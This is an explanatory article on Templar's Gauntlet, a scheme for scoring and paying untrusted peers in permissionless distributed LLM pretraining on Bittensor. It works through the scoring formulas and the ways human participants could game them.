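# Templar's Gauntlet mechanism for scoring and paying untrusted contributors to language model pretraining

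## The problem Gauntlet addresses and the system it runs on

Gauntlet is a set of rules for scoring and paying people who train a language model together over the internet. Participation is permissionless, meaning anyone can register, and nobody checks who they are or controls what hardware they use. Participants called peers each train a copy of the model and propose changes to it. Other participants, called validators, estimate how much each proposal improves the model, and a blockchain pays the peers in newly issued cryptocurrency according to those estimates.

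*Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* introduced Gauntlet in May 2025, together with its first live run, which produced a model of 1.2 billion parameters. Its authors were Joel Lidin, Amir Sarfi, Evangelos Pappas and Samuel Dare of Templar AI; Eugene Belilovsky of Concordia University and the research institute Mila; and Jacob Steeves of the Opentensor Foundation, an organization behind Bittensor, the blockchain on which Gauntlet runs. The paper appeared as a preprint on arXiv, at the 2025 Distributed Artificial Intelligence conference and at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop.

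### Training one model in many places

Pretraining is the first and usually the most expensive stage in making a language model. The model is a large mathematical function, and pretraining adjusts its numbers, called parameters, until it predicts text well. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each word or word fragment that actually came next, averaged over a sample of text. If the model assigned that fragment a probability of one quarter, the loss on it is 1.39; if it assigned one half, the loss is 0.69. Training software computes the gradient, which shows the direction of change in each parameter that raises the loss, and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.

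Large developers spread pretraining over thousands of chips that exchange gradients after every step. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2026), which describes a later Gauntlet run with 72 billion parameters, attributes the need for costly, tightly connected data centers to this constant exchange. Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for it, so peers in Gauntlet send pseudo-gradients, which are smaller. A pseudo-gradient is a compressed proposal for changing the shared model, which a peer derives from training on its own data. In the 72-billion-parameter run, a peer trained alone for 30 steps, subtracted its new parameters from its starting parameters, and compressed the difference more than 146-fold.

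The shared model then changes by the rule

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − α Σ_k w_k Δ_k

Here θ_{t−1} and θ_t are the model's parameters before and after round t, Δ_k is the pseudo-gradient from peer k, w_k is the weight it receives, and the sum runs over all K peers. The learning rate α sets the step size. Many existing distributed training schemes fit this rule, and Gauntlet can in principle work with any of them as long as the peers stay synchronized. It adds a way to choose the weights w_k, and the payments that go with them, when the peers are untrusted.

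For the first run, the team produced the Δ_k with a compression method called DeMo (Decoupled Momentum Optimization). Each peer adds its new gradient to a running buffer, applies a discrete cosine transform to chunks of the buffer, and sends only the largest coefficients. The rest stays in the buffer for later rounds. After combining the contributions, every peer keeps only the sign of each entry, so each parameter moves up or down by α.

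A round begins with all peers holding the same parameters. They train for a fixed period, each partly on data assigned only to that peer for the round. Each peer must then publish its pseudo-gradient during a short interval called the "put window"; the validator ignores anything that arrives earlier or later. A peer publishes by writing a file to its own cloud storage bucket. It has already posted the bucket's read-access keys on the blockchain, so the validator and all other peers can fetch the file. The validator tests a sample of the submissions, updates its scores, and names the Top-G, the small group of high-scoring peers whose updates count in that round. Every peer downloads the Top-G's files, combines them with the same weights, and applies the result. A peer can apply a different combination on its own machine, but its parameters then differ from the validator's and its score falls.

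The buckets let peers share data without connecting directly to one another, which avoids trouble with firewalls. The storage provider's timestamps, compared with blockchain time, also give everyone a common clock for the put window. However, the run depends on the provider's reliability. For the larger model, the provider was a single company, Cloudflare, even though the system was otherwise open to anyone.

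### Why every peer must hold the same model

A pseudo-gradient is a displacement from a particular set of starting parameters. The validator scores it by applying it to its own copy of the model and measuring the loss before and after. If the peer started from different parameters, its pseudo-gradient may barely improve the validator's copy, or may damage it, even if the peer trained honestly. The score then can't distinguish bad work from a mismatched starting point.

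Lidin and colleagues learned this from an earlier version of the system, which let the models held by peers and validators drift partly apart. When two peers produced different losses, it was hard to tell whether the pseudo-gradients differed in quality or the underlying models had diverged. They give no measurements from that version, so the case rests on their engineering experience and the logic of the test, which seems sound. They add that even training methods that tolerate drift need the copies to stay close, and that this is harder to encourage when the validator has no single reference model to compare against.

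Methods that let peers' copies of the model diverge handle uneven connections more easily and can overlap communication with computation. Gauntlet keeps the copies in step, so a peer that misses a few rounds must catch up before its work is useful. The sign step in DeMo makes the combined updates small enough to store, so a late or restarted peer can load a checkpoint (a copy of the model, saved occasionally) and replay the updates since.

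### Scoring results or repeating the work

Paying strangers to train a model gives them a reason to do less training than they claim. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) describes a lazy provider who stops early and returns an approximate result, and a malicious one who poisons the data or plants a backdoor. Two earlier training runs over the internet, INTELLECT-1 with 10 billion parameters and Psyche Consilience with 40 billion, avoided most of the problem by admitting only approved participants. A permissionless run, which anyone can join, needs a way to check the work that participants submit.

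In theory, a cryptographic proof could show that a peer ran its program correctly. Arun and colleagues estimate that this takes at least ten thousand times as much computation as running the program. Proving one training step takes about 15 minutes for a network of 125 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. Practical schemes instead check peers by repeating some of their work.

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) had the trainer log intermediate states of the model and the batches of data used between them. A verifier repeats some of these stretches of training and checks that each ends near the recorded state. An exact match isn't required because different chips round numbers differently. To save money, the verifier repeats only the stretches with the largest changes. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes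 how later researchers forged logs that stayed within the tolerance and evaded the selection rule. Zhao, Chen and colleagues instead fix the random seeds in advance and check stretches at random, aiming to make cheating unprofitable even if some of it goes undetected.

Verde offers a firmer guarantee. A client gives the same training program to two or more providers. If their results differ, a referee compares hashes (short digital fingerprints) of their saved states to find the first training step where they differ, then the first differing operation within that step, and recomputes only that operation. The referee can identify the correct result as long as at least one provider is honest. But the model must be trained at least twice, and the method works only if honest providers get results that are identical to the last bit. Arun and colleagues wrote software to ensure this, but it added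 67% to the training time of a one-billion-parameter Llama model on one type of GPU and 374% on an older one, and it did not yet support training across several GPUs.

Gauntlet's closest relative is another Bittensor project, *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025), which splits one model into layers and assigns them to different participants. This lets people join even if their hardware could not hold a whole model. A validator secretly follows a randomly chosen participant, reruns part of that participant's training and compares the outputs. Pay then depends on the amount of work processed. Quinque and colleagues concede that participants cannot improve the training algorithm for now, because an improved method would fail the comparison just as a fraudulent one would.

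All three schemes need a prescribed computation to compare against. A peer who processes twice the prescribed data, or finds better training settings, departs from that computation but improves the model. Lidin and colleagues want to pay such a peer more, so they measure the improvement and largely disregard how the peer achieved it. The test also takes fairly little computation, because the validator only runs the model on small batches of text, whereas a recomputing verifier must calculate gradients too.

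Gauntlet does not verify what a peer did. The fall in loss it measures on a small sample is a noisy estimate, and the design implies that a harmful change would pass the test if it left the loss on ordinary text untouched. A client who must know that a particular program ran on particular data would do better with something like Verde. Gauntlet's approach is more attractive for a shared pretraining run, where the peers' ingenuity is part of what the organizers hope to buy, but it relies heavily on the score.

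### What Bittensor supplies

Bittensor handles registration, stake and payment. It is divided into subnets, separate markets that each reward one kind of work. Gauntlet runs on Subnet 3. Bittensor's *Understanding Incentive Mechanisms* explains that a subnet's creator designs the task and the scoring rule and must also keep participants from exploiting them. The chain calculates payments from the lists of scores that validators submit, without checking the quality of the pseudo-gradients itself.

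To become a validator, a participant needs stake, which is tokens put at risk as an economic commitment by the validator or its backers. By default, only the 128 participants with the most stake on a subnet may score others. Bittensor's *Emissions* gives the default split of newly issued tokens: 18% to the subnet's owner, 41% to miners (Bittensor's word for Gauntlet's peers) and 41% to validators and their backers. Owners can now change the split within limits, including at least 33% for miners and at most 50% for validators. The chain pays out every 360 blocks by default, or about every 72 minutes, so a subnet that issues one token per block has 147.6 tokens for its miners at each payout under the default split. Gauntlet's scores determine each peer's share of those tokens. A good round of training does not increase the number of tokens, though the token's market price may rise.

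Validators can score the same miner differently, and the chain reconciles their scores through a procedure called Yuma consensus. For each miner, it finds the highest score supported by validators holding at least half of the stake, and lowers any higher score to that level. In an example from Bittensor, three validators with 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake give a miner scores of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10. Only the first supports 0.60, but the first two together support 0.20, so the chain lowers the 0.60 to 0.20. The miner then receives 26.1% of the miners' pay instead of 33.5%. Validators who overrate a miner also lose income, because their own pay depends on their scores after the cut.

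The protection assumes that honest validators hold a majority of the staked tokens. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus* states this assumption, and its simulations show that the margin shrinks as honest validators disagree more with each other. A handful of people can hold a majority of the stake. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, examined 64 subnets up to February 2025 and found that in over half of them, fewer than 1% of wallets held 51% of the stake. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, a company in the same line of business. A low percentage is also partly to be expected, because the count of wallets includes miners, who need little stake. A change to the token system right after the study period may also have shifted the figures.

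Even well-intentioned validators may skip checks, because checking costs money. In what is known as the verifier's dilemma, a validator who tests mostly honest peers almost never catches anyone and could save money by not testing, but once validators stop testing, cheating becomes profitable. Yuma consensus discourages validators from making up scores, since invented scores stray from the majority and earn them less, but it does not deal with validators who copy scores. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) reported that some validators did no evaluation, reused other validators' published scores, and earned at least as much as honest ones.

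Opentensor's remedy makes validators commit to their scores in encoded form and reveal them later, so that a copier has only old scores to copy. The proof of its benefit covers a single round and requires conditions to change enough between rounds that a copier would lose more by using old scores than it would spend on honest testing. Gauntlet may not meet that condition, because its scores are running measures that smooth out the noise of single rounds, so last round's scores should usually be a decent guess at this round's. This is an inference from Gauntlet's formulas, which Opentensor's working paper predates.

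Yuma consensus also covers only the payments. For the model itself, Lidin and colleagues describe an implementation in which the validator with the highest stake alone supplies the Top-G list and the location of the checkpoints that new or restarted peers load. Other validators can outvote it on pay, but a faulty list would reach every peer that followed it. Lidin and colleagues present this as a simplification that later versions could decentralize.

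Control of the underlying network was openly disputed in April 2026, when Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. All four Templar authors had worked on the 72-billion-parameter run at Covenant AI. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Steeves, his former co-author and a co-founder of Bittensor, of keeping authority over a supposedly decentralized network. Dare also alleged that Steeves had suspended the company's emissions. Steeves replied that he has no power to do so, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*.

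## From loss improvement to token payments

To calculate a peer's pay, the validator measures how much the peer's uploaded pseudo-gradient lowers the loss, ranks the peer against a few others, uses that ranking to update a running rating, and converts all the ratings into shares of the available tokens. The validator does these calculations on its own machine, and only the shares go onto the blockchain.

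### Measuring one update

A peer's LossScore is the fall in loss when the validator applies that peer's pseudo-gradient, Δ, to its own copy of the model:

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here L is the loss, θ stands for the copy's parameters, D is a small random sample of the training text, and β sets the size of the test step. If the loss falls from 2.900 to 2.897, the LossScore is 0.003. An update that raises the loss gets a negative score.

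Lidin and colleagues set β to a fixed fraction of the learning rate α, so the test step is smaller than the step the shared model takes. They do this because a single update is noisy. Each peer trains on a limited amount of text, and its pseudo-gradient reflects the quirks of that text as well as changes that help in general. Averaging the updates of 15 peers cancels many of the quirks, but a test of one peer's update includes all of them. The effect of the step size shows up in the usual second-order approximation to the loss:

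LossScore ≈ β g·Δ − ½ β² ΔᵀHΔ

In this formula, g is the gradient of the loss and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. The left-hand term is the gain from moving downhill, which is proportional to β. The other term is the penalty for overshooting, which grows with the square of β and with noise in Δ. Suppose that at the full learning rate an update has a gain of 4 units and an overshooting penalty of 5, for a score of −1. Halving the step cuts the gain to 2 and the penalty to 1.25, so the same update scores +0.75. Lidin and colleagues observed that large test steps did produce more negative scores, and also less consistent rankings of the peers.

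The paper's pseudocode, Algorithm 1, uses a different test. It moves the model to θ − α Sign(Δ), using the full learning rate and only the sign of each entry in the update. Taking the sign is consistent with the rest of the paper, where the validator does so during evaluation to match the way the shared model changes. Using the full learning rate, however, contradicts the advice in the text. Perhaps the validator used β Sign(Δ), but this is unclear from the paper. Taking the sign also means that a peer can't change its score by multiplying its whole update by ten, as it could if the validator used the raw update.

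Both versions test each update alone, so fifteen nearly identical updates could each earn a good LossScore, even though averaging them would improve the model little more than applying one. LossScore is a reasonable estimate of how good an update is, but a poorer estimate of how much worse the shared model would be if the peer who submitted it left.

### Few tests and unstable scores

Lidin and colleagues found that LossScores swing too much to pay each peer by its average score over time, which would be the simplest method. A peer that changes nothing about its training can get very different scores in adjacent rounds. Scores should also shrink as training goes on, because the loss falls quickly at the start and slowly later.

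These swings would matter less if the validator tested every peer in every round, since all peers would go through the same good and bad rounds. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, however, it could test only 5 peers per round. According to Templar's notes on the finished model, up to 250 peers were registered. If the validator chose among 250 uniformly at random, it would test each peer once every 50 rounds on average. A round lasted 84 seconds, according to Learn Bittensor's introductory web page *τemplar*, so 50 rounds took 70 minutes, about as long as the default interval between payouts.

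Chance would make the gaps between tests uneven. A peer would have about a 5% chance of going 150 rounds, or three and a half hours, without a test. Any two peers would be tested in the same round only about once every three days. An average of raw scores would therefore depend heavily on which rounds a peer was tested in.

The peers' ranking within a round was more stable. Lidin and colleagues observed that peers who processed more data tended to get better LossScores than others tested in the same round. Gauntlet therefore uses only the ranking, not the LossScores themselves. Luck probably still affects the ranking, because Algorithm 1 appears to draw the random text separately for each peer, and an update may help more on one sample than on another.

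The validator has thousands of five-way rankings, but most pairs of peers have never appeared in the same ranking. Organizers of online games have much the same problem when they rate players.

### From rankings to ratings

Gauntlet borrows its solution from those games. *OpenSkill* (Joshy, 2024) presents an open-source library that rates players from match results, including matches with many players or teams. The older Elo system, designed for chess, handles only two sides at a time. In one of Joshy's tests, on matches from the video game Overwatch, OpenSkill predicted the winner 87.6% of the time, compared with 92.4% for TrueSkill, a proprietary rival, but ran more than three times as fast. A validator that rates five peers every minute and a half gains little from the speed, but it may benefit from the open license.

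OpenSkill gives each player a mean m, its best estimate of the player's skill, and an uncertainty s. By default, new players start with m = 25 and s = 8.33. According to OpenSkill's *User Manual*, a player with a mean of 25 and an uncertainty of 8 has a 95% chance of having a true skill between 9 and 41, so the initial rating carries very little information.

After a match between two players, the library's recommended method, the Plackett-Luce model, calculates how likely the winner had been to win:

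p = e^(m_w/d) / (e^(m_w/d) + e^(m_l/d)), where d = √(s_w² + s_l² + 2b²)

The subscripts w and l stand for the winner and the loser. The parameter b, 25/6 by default, allows for variation in a player's performance from match to match. The winner's mean rises by (s_w²/d)(1 − p), and the loser's falls by (s_l²/d)(1 − p), so the ratings change more when the result is less expected.

Two new players each have a 50% chance of winning. With the default settings in OpenSkill's source code (*Plackett-Luce Model*), d is about 13.2 and each mean moves by 2.6 points. The winner's mean rises to about 27.6, the loser's falls to about 22.4, and the uncertainty of both falls to 8.07. If they play again, the earlier winner has a 60% chance of winning. A second win would raise its mean by 2.0 points, but a loss would move both means by 3.0. The changes also shrink as uncertainty falls, so the rating of a peer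 with a long record changes slowly when its work gets better or worse.

The same code handles Gauntlet's five-way comparisons. Five new peers would end their first match with means, from first place to last, of 27.7, 26.8, 25.7, 24.1 and 20.7. The last-place peer loses 4.3 points, while the winner gains only 2.7. A four-player example in OpenSkill's *Ordinals Explained* shows the same lopsided pattern. Lidin and colleagues don't say which of OpenSkill's five models they used, or with what settings, so Gauntlet's numbers may differ.

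They also don't say which OpenSkill statistic serves as the LossRating, the single number that Gauntlet takes from this system. Candidates include the mean m and m − 3s, a deliberately cautious figure that OpenSkill recommends for sorting players. The choice matters a lot for newcomers. A new peer has a mean of 25, the same as an established peer of average skill. Under m − 3s, the new peer starts at 0, while an established peer with the same mean and an uncertainty of 3 has a rating of 16.

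Whichever statistic Gauntlet uses, the rating ignores the size of each improvement. OpenSkill converts the scores to ranks before updating the ratings, so a peer gains as much from a narrow win as from a wide one. This protects the ratings from a single extreme score, but it also weakens the link between pay and usefulness. Learn Bittensor says the biggest improvements earn the most, which is true only to the extent that they change a peer's rank. A peer that already beats nearly everyone has little reason to improve further, and a peer with a tiny but reliable advantage can build a much higher rating than its rivals.

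Ranking also ignores whether an update improved the model. If all five updates in a round made the model worse, the least harmful would still come first and its peer's rating would rise. Lidin and colleagues expect malicious updates to get highly negative LossScores, which should let the system quickly downgrade the peers responsible. But a peer whose update comes last loses the same number of rating points whether the update was ruinous or slightly unhelpful. Repeated tests can still push down a persistent saboteur's rating.

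In the 72-billion-parameter run, Lidin and colleagues again tested only a subset of peers in each round, and they kept an OpenSkill ranking across rounds to make the results more stable.

### From ratings to pay

The validator multiplies the rating by a second quantity:

PeerScore = μ × LossRating

The assigned-data score, μ, is a running average, between −1 and 1, that tracks whether a peer's update helps more on its assigned data than on random data. OpenSkill uses the same letter for a player's mean skill, which is a different quantity. A peer whose μ is zero has a PeerScore of zero, even if its rating is excellent. Since μ starts at zero, every newcomer begins with a PeerScore of zero.

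Multiplication works well as long as the LossRating is positive. If Gauntlet uses the cautious statistic m − 3s, some ratings will be negative, and for those peers a lower μ will produce a higher PeerScore. In the five-way match above, the new peer that came last would have a rating of −3.6, so its PeerScore would be +0.36 with a μ of −0.1 and −0.36 with a μ of +0.1. The peer would score better by neglecting its assigned data. Using the mean m would largely avoid this, since it starts at 25 and would have to fall a long way to become negative. The problem follows from the formulas, but Lidin and colleagues don't discuss it.

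To turn PeerScores into pay, the validator subtracts the lowest PeerScore from each peer's, raises the result to a power c, and divides by the total:

share = (PeerScore − min)^c / Σ (PeerScore − min)^c

Lidin and colleagues set c to 2, aiming to make one strong peer more profitable than several weak ones. An invented example with four peers, using the mean as the LossRating, shows how the formula works:

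| Peer | μ | LossRating | PeerScore | Above the lowest | Squared | Share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 23 | 529 | 61.5% |
| B | 0.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 306.25 | 35.6% |
| C | 0 | 25 | 0 | 5 | 25 | 2.9% |
| D | −0.2 | 25 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

In the default case, the subnet pays its miners 147.6 tokens at a payout. A receives 90.8 tokens, B 52.5, C 4.3 and D none. A's PeerScore is 44% higher than B's, but A earns 73% more. Without squaring, A's share would be 50.5% and C's 11%.

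C gets paid despite a score of zero because D scored lower. The formula measures each peer's score relative to the lowest score, so pay also depends on how low that score is. If D's PeerScore fell to −20, C's share would rise from 2.9% to 13.8% and A's would drop to 49.8%, even though neither had changed its work.

These small payments can add up when there are many peers. Suppose 15 peers score 18, one scores −5, and the other 234 score zero. Each of the 234 would receive only 0.18% of the pay, but together they would receive 42%. The real distribution of scores may have been different, and weak peers may not last long. Learn Bittensor warns that miners who run the default code without improving it lose their registration. Still, a rule that paid nothing for scores of zero or below would have avoided the problem.

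### Who gets into the model

Every peer with a PeerScore above the lowest gets a share of the tokens, but only the Top-G peers contribute to the shared model. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, G was 15, so each of those peers had a weight w of 1/15 in the combined update, and all the others had a weight of zero.

The 15th-ranked peer therefore counts as much as the first, though it may earn far less. The 16th may earn almost as much as the 15th, but its update does not affect the model in that round. With 250 peers, up to 234 could be paid for updates that were never applied to the model. Lidin and colleagues chose equal weights for simplicity and see the surplus peers as useful redundancy, since another good peer can quickly replace one that becomes unreliable. For the 72-billion-parameter run, they kept only slightly more active peers than places in the update.

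Sparse testing also affects what goes into the model. If the validator picks 5 of 250 peers at random each round, it will test an average of 0.3 of the Top-15 per round. In about 73% of rounds, it won't measure the loss for any of the 15 updates before they go into the model. Those updates are accepted based on their peers' past results and the fast checks, which always cover the current Top-G but don't measure the loss.

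The validator periodically posts the pay shares to the blockchain. Bittensor calls these shares weights, but they are separate from the weights w in the model update. By default, a validator can post them at most once every 100 blocks, which is about 20 minutes or roughly 14 rounds of training. According to Learn Bittensor's *Weights*, the latest shares stay in force until the validator replaces them. At each payout, the chain reconciles the shares from different validators through Yuma consensus and issues the tokens.

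## Checks against copying, idling and sabotage

Peers can read one another's uploads, and the scoring rules are published, so a peer can try to earn a good score without doing the training. A hostile peer can try to damage the model. Gauntlet deals with most kinds of cheating through the assigned-data score, μ, which it multiplies by a peer's rating to get the PeerScore.

### Copied updates

Every peer downloads the Top-G's files, so a lazy peer could fetch a good update during the put window and upload it as its own before the window closes. Someone with several registrations could also upload one update under all of them. Each copy would get about the same LossScore as the original.

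To prevent this, Gauntlet requires each peer to include its own assigned text in its training. When the validator tests the peer, it measures the LossScore on assigned text and on random text, and updates μ:

μ ← γμ + (1 − γ) · sign(LossScore on assigned data − LossScore on random data)

The sign is +1 if the update helps more on the assigned text and −1 if it helps less. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much past tests count. Training on a text usually lowers the loss on that text more than on others, so an honest peer should pass most tests. If it passes 80% of them, its μ settles near 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copied update comes from training on another peer's assigned text, so the copier passes about half the time, and its μ and PeerScore settle near 0.

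Lidin and colleagues don't give the value of γ. If it were 0.9, a copier's μ would have a standard deviation of 0.23, and at any moment nearly one copier in five would have a μ above 0.2. An honest newcomer's μ would average 0.39 after ten tests. With 5 of 250 peers tested per round, those ten tests would take almost 12 hours.

A peer could raise its μ by training repeatedly on its assigned text. Learn Bittensor calls this overfitting and says the subnet gives lower scores for it. The lower score comes from the LossRating, which depends on random text, so a peer needs to do well on both measures.

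Partial copying is harder to stop. Because only the sign counts, a peer could train briefly on its assigned text, blend the result into a copied update, and pass with a tiny but consistent advantage. Noise in the test limits this, since one sample of text may be easier to improve on than the other. The noise also hurts a peer that processes ten times the required text, because the assigned text is then only a tenth of its training.

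In the 72-billion-parameter run, the peers' assigned texts could overlap, which weakens the test. Suppose a copied update passes 80% of tests on text that the copier shares with the honest peer it copied, and 50% on the rest. If half of the copier's text is shared, it passes 65% of tests and its μ settles near 0.3, half the honest peer's score. If all of it is shared, the test can't distinguish the copier from the honest peer. Lidin and colleagues don't say how much the texts overlapped. They say that Gauntlet filtered out submissions suspected of copying, but they don't explain how. *v2.1.19*, a release of Templar's software (joellidin, 2026), lists changes to code that included a function called "check_uid_index_overlap". The name suggests that the function directly compared different peers' uploads, but it doesn't show whether validators used the result in scoring.

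### Idle peers and stale models

The validator runs the loss test on only a few peers in each round, so it also runs fast checks on a larger group, which always includes the current Top-G. In the 72-billion-parameter run, it checked every peer. A peer fails if it uploads nothing, uploads outside the put window, or sends data with the wrong dimensions or type.

It also fails if its copy of the model is too far from the validator's. Each peer sends two parameter values from every tensor (a block of the model's parameters), and the validator calculates

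SyncScore = (1/αN) Σ |θ_validator − θ_peer|

where N is the number of values compared. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run each update moved every parameter by α, so the SyncScore roughly counts the steps separating the two copies. Suppose α is 0.0001 and four sampled values differ by 0.0002, 0.0004, 0.0004 and 0.0006. The average difference is 0.0004 and the SyncScore is 4, which is over the threshold of 3.

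Lidin and colleagues call SyncScore a heuristic, and it can miss a peer that is well behind, because a parameter that moves up in one round and down in the next ends where it began. If every parameter kept moving in the same direction, a peer would exceed the threshold of 3 on its fourth missed round. If the directions were random, the expected score would take about 15 rounds, or 21 minutes, to do so. The update rule published for the later run has no sign step, so a SyncScore calculated this way would no longer count steps.

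The check also relies on values the peer reports, so a peer with a stale model could copy the right values from a peer that had kept up. The January 2026 release by joellidin compared the same two positions in each tensor, which would make copying easier. But a false report wouldn't improve the peer's update, so the peer could still do badly when the validator next tested the update's effect on the loss.

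Each time a peer fails any of the fast checks, the validator multiplies the peer's μ by 0.75. After five failures in a row, μ falls to 24% of its earlier value. This takes seven minutes for a Top-G peer, which the validator checks every round. In the earlier pay example, five failures would cut peer A's μ from 0.6 to 0.14 and its share of the pay from 61.5% to 20.6%.

Recovery is much slower, because only loss tests can raise μ again. With a γ of 0.9 and a test every 50 rounds, an honest peer whose μ had fallen from 0.6 to 0.14 during a seven-minute internet outage would need about 17 hours to get back to 0.5.

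The penalty raises the score of a peer with a negative μ instead of lowering it. Multiplying −0.2 by 0.75 gives −0.15, so failing to upload would raise the PeerScore of a peer with a rating of 25 from −5 to −3.75. A μ of zero doesn't change. Under the published formulas, someone could register, never upload, keep a PeerScore of zero, and still receive a small payment as long as another peer's score was negative. The validator's software may handle missing uploads separately, and peers risk losing their registration if they earn little. Subtracting a fixed amount for each failure would have avoided both problems.

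Learn Bittensor describes miners who build a good reputation, then shut off their machines and rely on it, and says that ongoing monitoring addresses this. The fast checks should catch a peer whose machine is off, but they don't change its LossRating. If the peer returns, it still has its old rating and only needs to rebuild μ.

A more careful peer could keep its model up to date and upload a correctly formatted file on time, but do very little training. It would pass every fast check, and only the loss tests could expose it. In the 1.2-billion-parameter run, those tests would have come about 70 minutes apart. If the peer's updates did no better on assigned text than on random text, its μ would halve in about seven tests, or eight hours, with a γ of 0.9. Its rating would also fall, but slowly if it had a long record.

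### Registering many times

Lidin and colleagues squared the scores in the payment formula (c = 2) so that someone with ten GPUs would rather run one strong peer than ten weak ones, but they don't prove that this works.

Let S be the strong peer's score and s the score of each weak peer, both measured above the lowest score. The strong peer's pay is proportional to S², and the ten weak peers' combined pay to 10s². Splitting therefore earns more when s exceeds S/√10, or about 0.32S. For the rule to discourage splitting, a peer with ten GPUs must score more than three times as high as a peer with one.

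The ratings make such a gap unlikely. Suppose c = 2, the strong peer has a LossRating of 40 and the weak ones 25, all have a μ of 0.6, and the lowest PeerScore is zero. The PeerScores are then 24 and 15, so the ten weak peers together earn 3.9 times as much as the strong one. Making splitting unprofitable would require a c of about 5. If c stays at 2 and the LossRating is OpenSkill's mean, the strong peer would need a rating of 79 to make one registration worthwhile. To keep that rating under OpenSkill's default settings, it could lose to an average peer only about once in 10,000 comparisons.

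Splitting fails if the weak peers rank near the bottom, since s is then close to zero. Hardware also limits splitting. According to Lidin and colleagues, peers in the 72-billion-parameter run were expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, so an operator with eight couldn't divide them among several peers.

But an operator could register ten times without dividing its hardware. It could use all its GPUs to train one update on all ten assigned texts, then upload that update ten times. Each copy would pass the assigned-data test as often as a single strong peer that trained on the same amount of text, because each assigned text would again be a tenth of the mix. All ten copies would get the strong peer's rating, and together they would earn about ten times its pay before allowing for the larger total. This follows from the formulas, and squaring doesn't discourage it. Comparing uploads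 directly could catch exact duplicates, but the operator could vary them slightly.

Miners have an incentive to find such gaps. According to TAO Daily's *Covenant AI's TGIF Recap*, Covenant AI said miners "broke" the first version of Crusades within a day. Crusades is a later contest with different rules.

### What a payment rule can guarantee

Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, studied payment rules for open contests in which one person can easily enter under many identities. Anyone can submit a change to a shared solution, and a change that beats the best score becomes the new public starting point. Prizes for rank are easy to exploit. Zanolini and Le replayed one track of a real contest and found that its leading solver could have used two identities to take both first and second prize in one period, earning $9,600 instead of $6,000.

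If scores are exact, a simple remedy is to pay each accepted change for how far it raises the score, using a price schedule set in advance. A rise from 4 to 14 then earns the same total whether it comes in one step or several, and under one name or several. Zanolini and Le prove that among rules that depend only on a step's starting and ending scores, only rules of this kind resist both splitting and merging.

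Noisy scores make the problem harder. In one paper's training experiment, a check based on a single run accepted a change that only renamed a variable in 8 of 20 attempts. The paper also proves that any rule that pays for real improvements and never takes money back must, on average, pay something for a useless change. The proof assumes that a useless change could, by chance, get any score that a real improvement could.

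The proposed remedy is to charge a fee for each submission, at least as large as the average payment a useless submission would earn by luck, and to base payments on fresh measurements. In a simulated contest with a $20,000 budget, an operator who submitted 100 useless copies made $6,172 on average without a fee and roughly broke even with a fee of about $62. The fee is guaranteed to work only if verifiers are honest and the noise in each submission stays within a limit. Nothing enforces that limit, and useless submissions that were twice as noisy as planned made $10,036 despite the fee.

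Gauntlet has much the same conditions: open registration, public submissions and noisy scores. Its payments are never negative, and Lidin and colleagues do not describe a fee for each upload. A peer whose updates do nothing could, by luck, get any series of ranks and test results that a hard-working peer might get. The reasoning about luck therefore seems to carry over, but the theorem covers payments based on one submission's measurements, and a peer's pay in Gauntlet also depends on its history and its rivals.

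The remedy for copying when scores are exact suits Gauntlet less well. In Zanolini and Le's contests, each accepted change raises the score the next must beat, so a copy earns credit only for what it adds. Gauntlet's validator tests each update separately, so ten copies can all get full credit. The validator could apply updates in sequence and measure what each adds, but the scores would then depend on the order.

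Averaging each peer's added value over all possible orders of adding the peers, which gives its Shapley value, would not be enough either. Zanolini and Le cite research on data markets showing that copied data can defeat payments based on Shapley values. Research on federated learning, where participants train a shared model without pooling their data, has also found that participants can game contribution scores.

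### Oversized and harmful updates

On Christmas Day, almost certainly in 2024, someone discovered that they could disrupt the whole subnet by sending pseudo-gradients with very large values. Learn Bittensor reports that the developers stayed awake for 48 hours to fix the problem and that the attack led to stronger defenses. Its account gives no year, but Templar registered its subnet on October 31, 2024, according to Crucible Labs' *Bittensor Decentralized Training* (2024). The account also treats a 70-billion-parameter model as a future plan, and by Christmas 2025 the 72-billion-parameter run was close to its final phase.

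The attack works because each change to the shared model depends on the sum of the peers' proposals. If 14 peers propose +1 for some entry and an attacker proposes −1,000, the total is −986. Taking the sign of the sum, as in the 1.2-billion-parameter run, limits the change to a step of size α, but the attacker still chooses its direction.

Lidin and colleagues therefore also scale all contributions to the same length before adding them. They report that this greatly reduced the effect of faulty and malicious peers, and that it did not slow training in a simulation where everyone cooperated. They considered more elaborate defenses from earlier research, but many add considerable overhead or slow training.

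Normalization limits an attacker's influence but doesn't remove it, because an attacker can concentrate its whole contribution on a few entries. If each honest peer spreads its contribution evenly, one attacker among 15 can outvote the others on about 0.5% of the entries when the other 14 agree, and on about 7% when their proposals point in random directions. Several attackers in the Top-G could do more. Learn Bittensor says AI training tolerates only 5% to 7.5% of participants misbehaving, which would be about one peer in 15, but doesn't explain where the figure comes from.

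If the validator tests only the signs of an update, as in the pseudocode by Lidin and colleagues, the update's size doesn't affect its LossScore. Normalization, rather than the loss test, then has to guard against oversized updates. They nevertheless expect badly scaled contributions to get poor LossScores in many cases.

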